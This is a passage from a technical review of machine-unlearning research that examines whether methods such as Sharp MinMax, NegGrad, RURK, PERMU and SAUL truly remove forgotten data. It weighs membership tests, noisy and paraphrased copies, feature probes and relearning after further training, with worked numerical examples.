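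*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) warns that poor evaluation of approximate methods can create a false sense of privacy. A stronger alternative is a *likelihood-ratio* test for each example. For the photograph of the heron from above, it would work like this:

1. Train many models with the photograph in the data, and apply the unlearning method to each.
2. Train many other models without the photograph.
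3. Record the margin that every model gives the photograph, and fit a bell curve to each of the two groups.
4. Look at the margin from a new model, and guess the group whose curve makes that margin more likely.

If removal is exact, the guess is right half the time. This test could distinguish successful overfitting from overshooting. Suppose the retrained models' margins average −1.5, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The guess is right 60% of the time if deliberate overfitting brings the average to −2, and 99% of the time if ascent drives it to −6. Both versions misclassify the photograph, so a test that checks only whether answers are right would hardly distinguish them.

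The result also gives a lower bound on ε in the formal definition of unlearning. Suppose the test flags 20% of unlearned models and 1% of retrained ones. If δ is zero, the first rate can be at most e^ε times the second, so e^ε must be at least 20 and ε at least about 3. Such a test can disprove a claimed guarantee but can't prove one, because a better attack might still succeed. Applying the test to images in the retain set that resemble the forget images would show whether the unlearning step had affected them too.

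The main drawback is having to train so many models. But for CIFAR-100, Tang and Khanna already trained groups of original and retrained models to compute KLoM, so a rough version would mainly need additional runs of Sharp MinMax. Ten models per group would be enough to reveal a large overshoot, but too few to tell whether a test wrongly flags 1% of retrained models.

The choice of SAM could affect the result. Tang and Khanna present SAM as a way to reduce vulnerability to membership inference on the forget set, but *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Kim, Agiollo and colleagues, 2026), which Khanna co-wrote, is less favourable. It proves that, for a linear model that fits its training data perfectly, penalising sharpness reduces variance, which guarantees a greater advantage to attacks based on confidence or likelihood ratios.

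Lower variance can help an attacker tell two groups apart. If the groups' average margins differ by 1 and the standard deviation is 1, the best guess is right 69% of the time. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5 and the averages stay the same, this rises to 84%. Similarly, if SAM makes an unlearned model's outputs more consistent, an overshoot of a given size becomes easier to detect. Kim and colleagues' theorem concerns ordinary training in a linear model, so it does not establish that this happens with Sharp MinMax. It is still a reason to test the retain images too, since Sharp MinMax trains on them with SAM and their owners also have a privacy interest.

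## Whether removal at the exact samples also covers altered copies and related knowledge

A likelihood-ratio test on the heron photograph shows only how the model treats that exact file. A model that now gets the original wrong may still get a resized, brightened or recompressed copy right. Narrower forgetting does less damage to other images, but it also has less effect on altered copies of the image the owner wants to remove. The narrow dip described earlier, with a width of 0.2, lowers the output by 2 on the forget input, by 1.21 for a copy at distance 0.2 and by only 0.09 for one at distance 0.5.

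### What a deletion request covers

Tang and Khanna limit their claim to exact samples, which suggests a reply to this objection. A person who asks for one record to be removed is not asking for the removal of everything similar. A model retrained without that record may also recognise an altered copy, because it has learned about herons from other pictures. So recognising altered copies is a failure only to the extent that the unlearned model does it more often than the retrained one.

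That is the right standard, but it justifies the fewest correct answers on altered copies in the cases that best suit Sharp MinMax, where the images are highly memorised. The retrained model classifies an ordinary heron photograph and its copies correctly, so an unlearned model may do the same. But the retrained model gets only about 3% of the highly memorised CIFAR-100 images right, and it presumably does about as badly on lightly altered copies, since no other training image supplies the missing details. If an unlearned model got 40% of such copies right, about 37 percentage points would come from the removed photographs. A near copy contains the same private details as the record, so a request to remove the record reasonably covers the copy too.

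Tang and Khanna's artificial network gives some reason to expect that forgetting an image also affects near copies of it. When unlearning changes what a filter has stored about the image's noise, the filter's response to a copy changes in proportion to how much of that noise the copy shares. A copy that keeps 90% of the original noise, with the rest new, gets 90% of the change, as long as the filter stays active. A deep network could distinguish the copy from the original more sharply, so the effect on copies has to be measured.

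### Noisy copies of forgotten images

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, made measurements of this kind. For a forget image x with label y, they define *residual knowledge* as

r(x, y) = Pr[the unlearned model labels x′ as y] / Pr[the retrained model labels x′ as y]

where x′ is a random copy of x within a distance τ (tau). If the unlearned model recognises 60 of 100 noisy copies and the retrained model recognises 40, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that some trace of the image remains. The score for a whole forget set is the average over its images.

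They removed half the images of one class from CIFAR-10, a small five-class version of it, and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and made 100 noisy copies of each forget image. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the forget images still showed residual knowledge at a noise level of about 0.03, which a person would hardly notice. Further training on the retain set alone left the ratio about as high as in the original model.

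Methods that used ascent did better. Plain gradient ascent had a ratio below 1 even without noise, because it had over-forgotten the images. NegGrad, the tested method closest to Sharp MinMax, reduced residual knowledge almost as well as a remedy designed to do so. So the forgetting produced by ascent generally extended to slightly noisy copies of the images.

This is only mild reassurance, because the forget set was easy. The retrained model classified 90.5% of the CIFAR-10 forget images correctly, and the original model classified all of them correctly. Dividing the original model's accuracy by the retrained model's gives 1.10, which is roughly the highest score any method could get on the unaltered images. There was little memorised detail about these images for a method to leave behind. Faint noise is also a weak test, since a crop or a change of brightness alters far more of the picture.

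The ratio would be hard to interpret for highly memorised images. Recognising 7 copies in 100 when the retrained model recognises 1 gives a ratio of 7, while 98 against 92 gives 1.07, although the gap is six points in both cases. If the retrained model recognises none, the ratio is undefined. A difference in percentage points would be clearer. Scoring a second retrained model would show how much of the result is due to chance, as with KLoM. Hsu and colleagues instead assign retraining a ratio of exactly 1, by comparing a model with itself.

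The paper also contains a theorem that some disagreement is inevitable. It treats inputs as points on a sphere in d dimensions and assumes that unlearning satisfies the formal definition with parameters ε and δ. It also assumes that the unlearned and retrained models agree on at most half of the sphere. The probability that they disagree at x, or somewhere within τ of it, is then at least

[2δ / (1 − e^(−ε))] × {1 − O[exp(−2ε − (d − 1)τ²/2)]}

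where O[...] means at most a constant times the expression. The reason is geometric. In many dimensions, nearly every point on a sphere lies close to any region that covers half of it, so a short step from almost anywhere reaches a point of disagreement. With the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image and τ = 0.1, the exponential term is below one in a million.

"Inevitable" overstates this result, though. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the first factor is about 0.03, so the theorem guarantees disagreement only about 3% of the time. It also doesn't show which of the two models labels the copy correctly, so a disagreement could just as well mean that the unlearned model has forgotten too much.

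The proposed remedy, RURK, minimises

(average loss on the retain set) − λ × (average loss on altered copies of the forget images)

where λ sets the strength of the forgetting. The method can search near each forget image for copies that the model still labels correctly, or save computation by using random copies. With τ at zero, it has the same form as NegGrad. A larger τ makes the model forget a region around each image, which is the opposite of fitting the exact file as narrowly as possible.

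On CIFAR-10, RURK suppressed residual knowledge more strongly than NegGrad at higher noise levels. The two were practically equal on the standard measures, with an average gap to the retrained model of 2.65 points for RURK and 2.71 for NegGrad. RURK overshot slightly, getting 14.6% of the forget images wrong compared with 9.5% for the retrained model. Hsu and colleagues regard ratios below 1 as tolerable. They acknowledge that an owner without a retrained model can only push the ratio down and cannot tell when it reaches 1.

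Very narrow forgetting can reveal that somebody requested deletion, which is worse than leaving an unnoticed trace. Suppose a model gets the heron photograph wrong but gets nearly all its noisy copies right. An ordinary model would rarely behave like this, so an outsider could look for signs of deletion by adding a little noise to a picture and checking whether the answer improves. Hsu and colleagues suggest a similar attack, based on the smallest change that makes a model recognise a forgotten image again. Revealing the request matters even to an owner who cares only about the exact record.

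### Traces in the internal features

A model can also misclassify an image and all its copies while its internal features still identify the class. Gao and colleagues, whose probes recovered a removed class after random relabelling, explain how. The last layer of a classifier has one list of weights, or vector, for each class. Multiplying that vector by an image's features gives the class's score. In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class cluster around their mean, and the class's vector points in the same direction as that mean.

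Gao and colleagues prove that, if the features stay fixed, NegGrad's best solution points the forgotten class's vector directly away from the class mean. For example, suppose the mean and the vector are both (1, 0), which gives a score of 1. Changing the vector to (−0.5, 0) lowers the score to −0.5 without changing the features.

They then ran NegGrad on the last layer alone to remove one CIFAR-10 class. Accuracy on that class fell to zero, and retain accuracy was 93.1%, slightly better than the 92.9% from updating the whole network. Forget accuracy can therefore fall to zero without anything being removed from the features.

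When they removed several classes at once, the traces were often larger. These are the probe's percentage accuracies on the removed classes:

| Removed classes | Original | Retrained | NegGrad | Random relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3 classes | 94.0 | 67.3 | 73.9 | 90.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 75.9 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 72.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes | 66.1 | 30.4 | 54.7 | 57.8 |

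NegGrad left no excess over the retrained model with a single CIFAR-10 class, but it left an excess of 24 points on Tiny-ImageNet, so gradient ascent evidently does not remove the features reliably.

It is unclear how far this applies to individual photographs. Reversing the "heron" vector would make the model miss every heron, including those in the retain set, so this shortcut works only for whole classes. To single out one photograph, unlearning has to use features that distinguish it from other herons. The photograph's details could still survive in the early layers while a later layer overrides them. Gao and colleagues train their probe on the whole dataset, including the forget set, so it could memorise the labels of scattered forget examples. Testing for surviving details would therefore require a probe trained only on retain images, with its forget accuracy compared on features from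 the unlearned and retrained models.

Their remedy fixes each class's vector to the mean of that class's features, so unlearning has to change the features. With SCRUB, this lowered the probe's accuracy on one removed CIFAR-10 class from 74.8% to 60.7%, well below the retrained model's. With NegGrad it made no real difference. The remedy also weakened SCRUB's visible forgetting, as the model's own accuracy on the removed class rose from zero to 33.8%. Gao and colleagues count a probe score below the retrained model's as an advantage. That makes sense for an owner who wants a concept gone, but the score is too low if the goal is to match a retrained model.

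### Rephrased questions and implied facts

For language models, the equivalent of an altered copy is a reworded question. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 13 unlearning methods and concluded that the methods typically erase only the exact wording. In one of their examples, after Ji and colleagues' assistant method was applied, the model named the wrong genre when asked what an invented author was known for. When they rephrased the question, it correctly answered French literature.

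The averages are less clear. The next table shows the length-adjusted probability, in percent, that Llama 2 gave to the correct answers after unlearning 5% of the TOFU data. PERMU is Wang and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Original wording | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| Prompt telling the model to forget | 90.2 | 64.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 83.4 | 60.2 |
| Negated task vector | 78.7 | 59.8 |
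| Assistant method | 97.8 | 64.0 |
| PERMU | 39.2 | 30.1 |

Every method did worse at forgetting the original wording than the rephrased one. The main failure is that most of them barely forgot anything, perhaps because Wang and colleagues adjusted the learning rates to keep the models comparably useful. The prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so its results roughly show where the model started. Compared with the prompt, gradient ascent lowered the probability by about 7% of its value for the original wording and 6% for the rephrased one, so the little forgetting that occurred seems to have carried over to the rephrased wording.

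PERMU came closest to the retrained model on both wordings. It adds noise to the names in a question so that the model can't recall the facts, subtracts a fraction of the model's normal predictions from the resulting ones, and then trains the model towards the difference.

Implied facts survived unlearning even more often. A model that has forgotten who Prince Charles's son is should also be unable to use that fact to give the son's birthday. On questions that require an extra step like this, the correct answer had a probability of 91.1% after gradient ascent and 70.3% after PERMU, compared with 19.1% for the retrained model. Both methods clearly fail by the retrained model's standard, though weak forgetting of the original facts could explain much of the gap.

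Other studies test several paraphrases of each question to see whether any of them draws out the answer. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) generated five paraphrases of each forget question with each of three language models, and found that some drew out answers that the original question no longer did. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) scores each fact by the worst result across its paraphrases. This is a sensible way to look for leaks, but comparison with a retrained model is essential because lucky guesses can look like leaks. A model that was never trained on a fact but guesses it correctly 5% of the time would get at least one of 15 independent attempts right 54% of the time. *Unlearning That Lasts* also notes that some TOFU questions need only a yes or no, which is much easier to guess.

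How widely the forgetting spreads may depend on how the model learned the fact. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025), unlearning was consistently more effective for facts that models had learned from several paraphrases than for facts learned from a single description. An owner can use this only by adding paraphrases before training. Paraphrased prompts failed to recover information removed with the method in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), which redirects the model's internal activations.

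Whether an owner should want removal to cover altered copies and related knowledge depends on the purpose of the request. TOFU uses fictional authors, so a model retrained without the removed text has no other source for the answers, and a correct answer to a rephrased question comes from that text. If a real fact also appears in hundreds of retained documents, a retrained model could still state it, and a request to remove one document gives no reason to erase the fact. Its survival is a failure only if the owner wants the knowledge itself removed.

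### What this means for Sharp MinMax

Nobody seems to have run any of these tests on Sharp MinMax as published. *SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) comes closest. It uses Sharp MinMax as a baseline for unlearning in language models and includes paraphrased TOFU questions in its evaluation, but it leaves out the mask that confines the overfitting to part of the model. Choi, Yang and Park also caution that, with their own method, forgetting that survives small changes to the weights may not survive altered prompts.

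Tang and Khanna's experiments provide limited evidence on this. They mention replacing the random alterations used in training with standard test processing before measuring accuracy, so the forget step apparently used altered versions of each image. If so, the forgetting should cover at least those kinds of alteration. Their experiments with blur and snow do not address the objection, which concerns a model that has unlearned the clean photograph and is then given a corrupted copy. In those experiments, they corrupted the images before unlearning them.

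## Whether the removal survives further training

The tests so far don't change the unlearned model's weights. But owners often continue training a model on new data, and anyone else who has the weights can do the same. The removed behaviour may then return, which researchers call *relearning*. The faster it returns, the less durable the removal was.

Sharp forgetting seems less likely to survive further training, because small changes to the weights change the forget loss a lot. A rival approach is therefore to find weights around which the forget loss is flat, so that later changes do not easily undo the forgetting.

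### An objective for flat forgetting

Fan and colleagues treat unlearning as a contest between the owner and an opponent who may shift the weights slightly to bring the removed material back. Their forget loss, ℓ, is low when the model has forgotten. The owner minimises

[maximum of ℓ(w + δ) over all shifts δ no longer than ρ] + λ × (retain loss at w)

Each training step applies sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) only to the forget loss. It shifts the weights in the direction that most weakens the forgetting, computes the gradient of the forget loss there, and adds λ times the ordinary gradient of the retain loss.

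For a small radius, the term in brackets is approximately ℓ(w) plus ρ times the length of its gradient. The same approximation works for Sharp MinMax's forget objective. If F is the ordinary loss on the forget set and ℓ is −F, the two objectives are

- flat forgetting: maximise F(w) − ρ · ‖gradient of F‖
- sharpness maximization: maximise F(w) + ρ · ‖gradient of F‖

The first term is the same in both, and the second has opposite signs. In the earlier example of two settings with a forget loss of 4, a radius of 0.1 would correspond to gradients of length 5 in the flat setting and 30 in the steep one.

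The difference between the two settings matters even more once ordinary training on the forget set begins. A longer gradient makes the step longer and the loss fall faster along it, so the loss drops in proportion to the square of the gradient's length. At a learning rate of 0.001, the first step lowers the loss by about 0.025 from the flat setting and 0.9 from the steep one, or 36 times as much.

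The methods also use different forget losses. Fan and colleagues mainly use negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the forget text as a bad answer and has a weaker effect once the model is much less likely than the original to produce that text. Sharp MinMax uses the negated ordinary loss, which does not weaken in this way. It also applies SAM to the retain set, where Fan and colleagues use the plain loss, and gives each set its own weights.

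### How much of the forgetting lasts

Fan and colleagues tested flat forgetting on the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They compared three unlearning methods with and without SAM, including gradient difference, which is close to NegGrad, and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations in three of its 32 layers. After unlearning, they trained the models further on small amounts of the removed material. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 25%. Choi and colleagues measured 63.7% for the same model before unlearning. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

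| Method | MMLU | WMDP: after unlearning | WMDP: after the mildest test | WMDP: after more data | WMDP: after more passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| Gradient difference | 43 | 27 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 46 | 28 | 35 | 56 | 47 |
| RMU | 57 | 34 | 61 | 64 | 64 |
| RMU with SAM | 57 | 34 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

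SAM slowed relearning in every case, with little loss of general knowledge. The benefit was large in the mildest test and when the same few examples appeared repeatedly. But with more data, even the model unlearned using NPO with SAM regained about three quarters of the accuracy it had lost. This is to be expected, because SAM's objective only covers weight shifts within a small radius, and longer training moves the weights well beyond it.

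The RMU results are the most relevant to Sharp MinMax. SAM barely helped RMU, and Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's weakness to the fact that it changes only a few layers, while further training can change all of them. When they extended SAM's shifts from the three edited layers to the first seven, the forgetting became more durable. Confining the forgetting to part of a network may therefore protect the model's other abilities but make the forgetting less durable. However, RMU also differs from the other methods in other ways, so the comparison does not establish that the number of layers is the cause.

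Flatness also may not fully explain SAM's advantage. Fan and colleagues tried four other ways to smooth the forget loss, including a penalty on the length of its gradient. By the approximation above, this penalty is nearly the same objective as SAM, yet after the most passes the model's accuracy was 57% with the penalty and 41% with SAM. All four alternatives did at least somewhat better than NPO alone.

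The gains were smaller on MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles or the Harry Potter books. For the books, the score for reproducing the text verbatim was 99.6 in the original model and zero after unlearning. Further training raised it to 67.5 with NPO and 58.4 with SAM added. For the news articles, the score returned to 56.6 with NPO and 51.5 with SAM added, close to the original 58.3. Knowledge of the articles' content also came back, with its score rising from 43.9 to 57.6 with NPO and from 42.3 to 54.7 with SAM added.

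The radius needs careful tuning. In the test on books, a radius a tenth as large gave no clear benefit, and a radius ten times as large cut the score for knowledge of the retained material from 35.5 to 23.9. Fan and colleagues write that the large radius stopped the model from forgetting effectively, but both forgetting scores were still zero before further training.

These experiments show that flat forgetting slows relearning, but they do not measure how much of the removed material was still in the weights. Further training on forget examples reteaches some of the missing information, so it would also improve a model that had been retrained without them. Recovery would point to a remaining trace only if the unlearned model improved faster than the retrained one, and Fan and colleagues do not report that comparison.

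### What flat forgetting costs

Choi and colleagues compared Fan and colleagues' flat forgetting method with Sharp MinMax, without its mask, when both had reduced WMDP accuracy to about 26%. MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% in the original model to 41.4% with flat forgetting and 53.5% with Sharp MinMax. On the TOFU questions about invented authors, with 1% of the data to forget, a combined score for the model's remaining knowledge was 55.2 for flat forgetting and 62.6 for Sharp MinMax. These results suggest that sharp forgetting does less damage to the rest of the model. Flatness itself may not cause the extra damage, however, since adding SAM to NPO lowered MMLU accuracy by only two points in Fan and colleagues' own experiment.

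SAUL, Choi and colleagues' method, keeps the flat forget objective but stops forgetting when it has gone far enough. The owner chooses a threshold α for the forget loss, and training minimises the retain loss subject to the forget loss staying above α, even after the worst small shift of the weights. A multiplier λ decides how hard to push:

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + μ × (α − forget loss)

Here μ sets how fast λ changes. Suppose α is 10, μ is 0.1 and λ starts at 0. If the forget loss is 8, λ rises to 0.2 and the forget update switches on. If the loss then reaches 13, the formula gives 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so λ returns to 0 and training continues only on the retain set.

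On the 1% TOFU test, SAUL scored 72.8, compared with 81.9 for the original model. It scored 57.3 without the stopping rule and 66.0 without SAM. SAUL did not always outperform Sharp MinMax, which scored 79.7 to SAUL's 76.9 with 10% of the data to forget.

SAUL's threshold keeps the loss from growing without limit, but it does not supply the missing targets that Georgiev and colleagues described. The owner still has to guess how high the loss should be. Choi and colleagues used a threshold of 10 in their main TOFU experiment, while a model guessing evenly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.8. A retrained model would have a far lower loss on ordinary English sentences, so SAUL over-forgets compared with retraining.

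It is also unclear how much more durable SAUL makes the removal. Choi and colleagues compare forgetting and general performance, and they caution that stability under small weight changes does not by itself mean a model will resist attempts to recover the removed data.

*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) introduces PRISM, a method that smooths the forgetting with respect to both the weights and the model's internal representations. Smoothing the weights alone may not be enough, since a model can be stable under further training and still answer a reworded question about the forgotten data. The paper reports better resistance to relearning and to prompts designed to get around the forgetting, and a better balance between forgetting, privacy and general performance. It also acknowledges that unlearning does not guarantee that all information is deleted.

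### Recovery without any forget examples

A more revealing test is to train the unlearned model on the retain set alone. The model never sees the forget examples during this training, so it cannot learn anything new from them.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, ran this test on image classifiers that had unlearned individual examples. Accuracy on the forget set was around 50% after unlearning and rose to nearly 100% after further training on retain data alone. The model retrained from scratch without the forget set stayed at 50%, so similarity between the forget and retain sets cannot explain the recovery. The information must have survived in the unlearned models' weights. The same recovery occurred with a wide variety of unlearning methods.

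This is the strongest evidence here that a model can match the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set without having forgotten that data. Like Tang and Khanna's work, it concerns removing individual images from a classifier, whereas the evidence for flat forgetting comes from language models. A model's owner might do this kind of training routinely, without intending to recover anything.

The earlier linear model, with a retain input of (1, 0) and a forget input of (0.6, 0.8), shows how such a recovery can happen. Retraining changes its weights from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0), which lowers the forget output from 1 to 0.6. Two unlearning steps could reach the same forget output:

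| Step | Weights after unlearning | Forget output | Weights after training on the retain input | Forget output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the shared weight | (0.33, 0.5) | 0.6 | (1, 0.5) | 1 |
| Lower the private weight | (1, 0) | 0.6 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |

The first step leaves the memorised detail, the 0.5, in place and hides it by damaging something the retain input needs. Further training repairs that damage and exposes the detail again. The second step removes the detail itself, and further training on the retain input doesn't change the weights because the model's output for it is already correct. The example exaggerates the visible damage, since a deep network could presumably hide a memorised image while still labelling nearly all its retain images correctly.

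This gives an argument for narrow forgetting that Tang and Khanna do not make. If overfitting to the forget set changes only private details, later training on the retain set creates no pressure to reverse the forgetting, even if it is sharp. Flatness matters more when further training directly opposes the forgetting. The argument is weaker for a deep network, where small-batch training changes many weights at once and could undo sharp forgetting by accident.

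Siddiqui and colleagues found that two properties of the weights predicted which models would resist relearning: the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights, and *linear mode connectivity*, which means that the loss stays low at every point on the line between them. Presumably, a model that is far from the original and separated from it by a barrier of high loss is less likely to return to it. They used this finding to design a new class of methods that achieved the best resistance so far.

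Distance predicts removal but does not guarantee it. In the linear example, the step that fails moves the weights by 0.67, while the step that lasts moves them by only 0.5. An owner could also move a model a long way by changing weights unrelated to the forget set.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses another way to move the model away from its original weights. It repeatedly blends the current weights with new random ones, which shrinks the weights and adds noise. If each round kept 90% of the current weights, ten rounds would leave about 35% of the original contribution. The aim is to return the model to something like its untrained state, from which learning is slow. This makes the forgetting more durable, but it would also erase the retained knowledge if the rest of the procedure didn't limit the damage.

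### Sharp MinMax under further training

Tang and Khanna tested durability by training their unlearned CIFAR-100 models on the whole forget set for one epoch. They report the rise in forget accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the highly memorised, middle and weakly memorised sets. The next table shows their results for the original model trained with SGD, at the lowest and highest of three learning rates.

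| Method and optimiser | Rise at the lowest rate | Rise at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| NegGrad, SGD | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| NegGrad, ASAM | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Sharp MinMax, SGD | 13.1 | 16.1 |
| Sharp MinMax, ASAM | 8.3 | 12.7 |
| Random relabelling, SGD | 7.1 | 9.6 |
| Random relabelling, ASAM | 6.2 | 8.4 |

Splitting the weights without ASAM made the forgetting less durable, which fits Fan and colleagues' explanation of RMU's weakness. Adding ASAM brought Sharp MinMax back to about the level of plain NegGrad, and the 0.3-point difference is too small to count as an advantage. Tang and Khanna conclude that SAM consistently improves resistance, but here it made almost no difference with NegGrad and was slightly worse at the highest rate. Random relabelling recovered the least.

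The rises are easier to compare as a share of the accuracy each method had removed. If Tang and Khanna used the same models as in their main experiments, with ASAM at radius 1.0, Sharp MinMax with ASAM started from an average forget accuracy of 50% and regained about a sixth of what it had lost. NegGrad with SGD started from 57% and regained a fifth, and Sharp MinMax with SGD started from about 61% and regained a third. By this measure, Sharp MinMax with ASAM does only slightly better than NegGrad.

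Tang and Khanna explain the result by saying that the effect of relearning is "effectively limited to the sharp terrains" because the retain and forget parts are geometrically distinct. This could explain why the model keeps its other abilities, but not why the forgetting would survive, since the forgetting is supposed to be in the sharp part. If relearning mainly affects that part, it should undo the forgetting quickly. Their mask also applies only during unlearning, and they do not describe restricting later training to either part.

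Two other explanations are at least as plausible. The forget step in the published pseudocode may really be ordinary SAM, in which case the improvement with ASAM would support Fan and colleagues' case for flatness. The forgetting could also last longer because the model is pushed further into error on the forget set. If further training raises an image's margin by 2, an image that starts at −1 becomes correct and one that starts at −6 stays wrong. Accuracy would then recover more slowly after an overshoot, whatever the shape of the loss, but the overshoot would weaken privacy.

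The test was also very mild. If the batch size was the same as in unlearning, an epoch on 3,000 images takes about a dozen weight updates, whereas unlearning took around 1,800. The learning rates ranged from a tenth to a fifth of the rate Tang and Khanna used for unlearning. Slow recovery over so few small updates is weak evidence of what would happen in a longer run.

Averaging over the three forget sets makes the rises look even smaller. After unlearning, the models labelled about 97% of the weakly memorised images correctly, so accuracy on that set could rise by only two or three points. If the models are the ones from the main experiments, accuracy on the other two sets must have risen by an average of at least 18 points for Sharp MinMax with SGD, 11 for Sharp MinMax with ASAM, and 12 for NegGrad with SGD.

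Tang and Khanna report no figure for a retrained model given the same further training, so it is unclear how much of any rise is recovery and how much is ordinary learning. They describe the experiment as a side issue and call for deeper work on how the loss landscape affects robustness. Their results suggest that Sharp MinMax with ASAM is not unusually fragile over a few small steps, but provide no evidence that sharpness makes its forgetting last.
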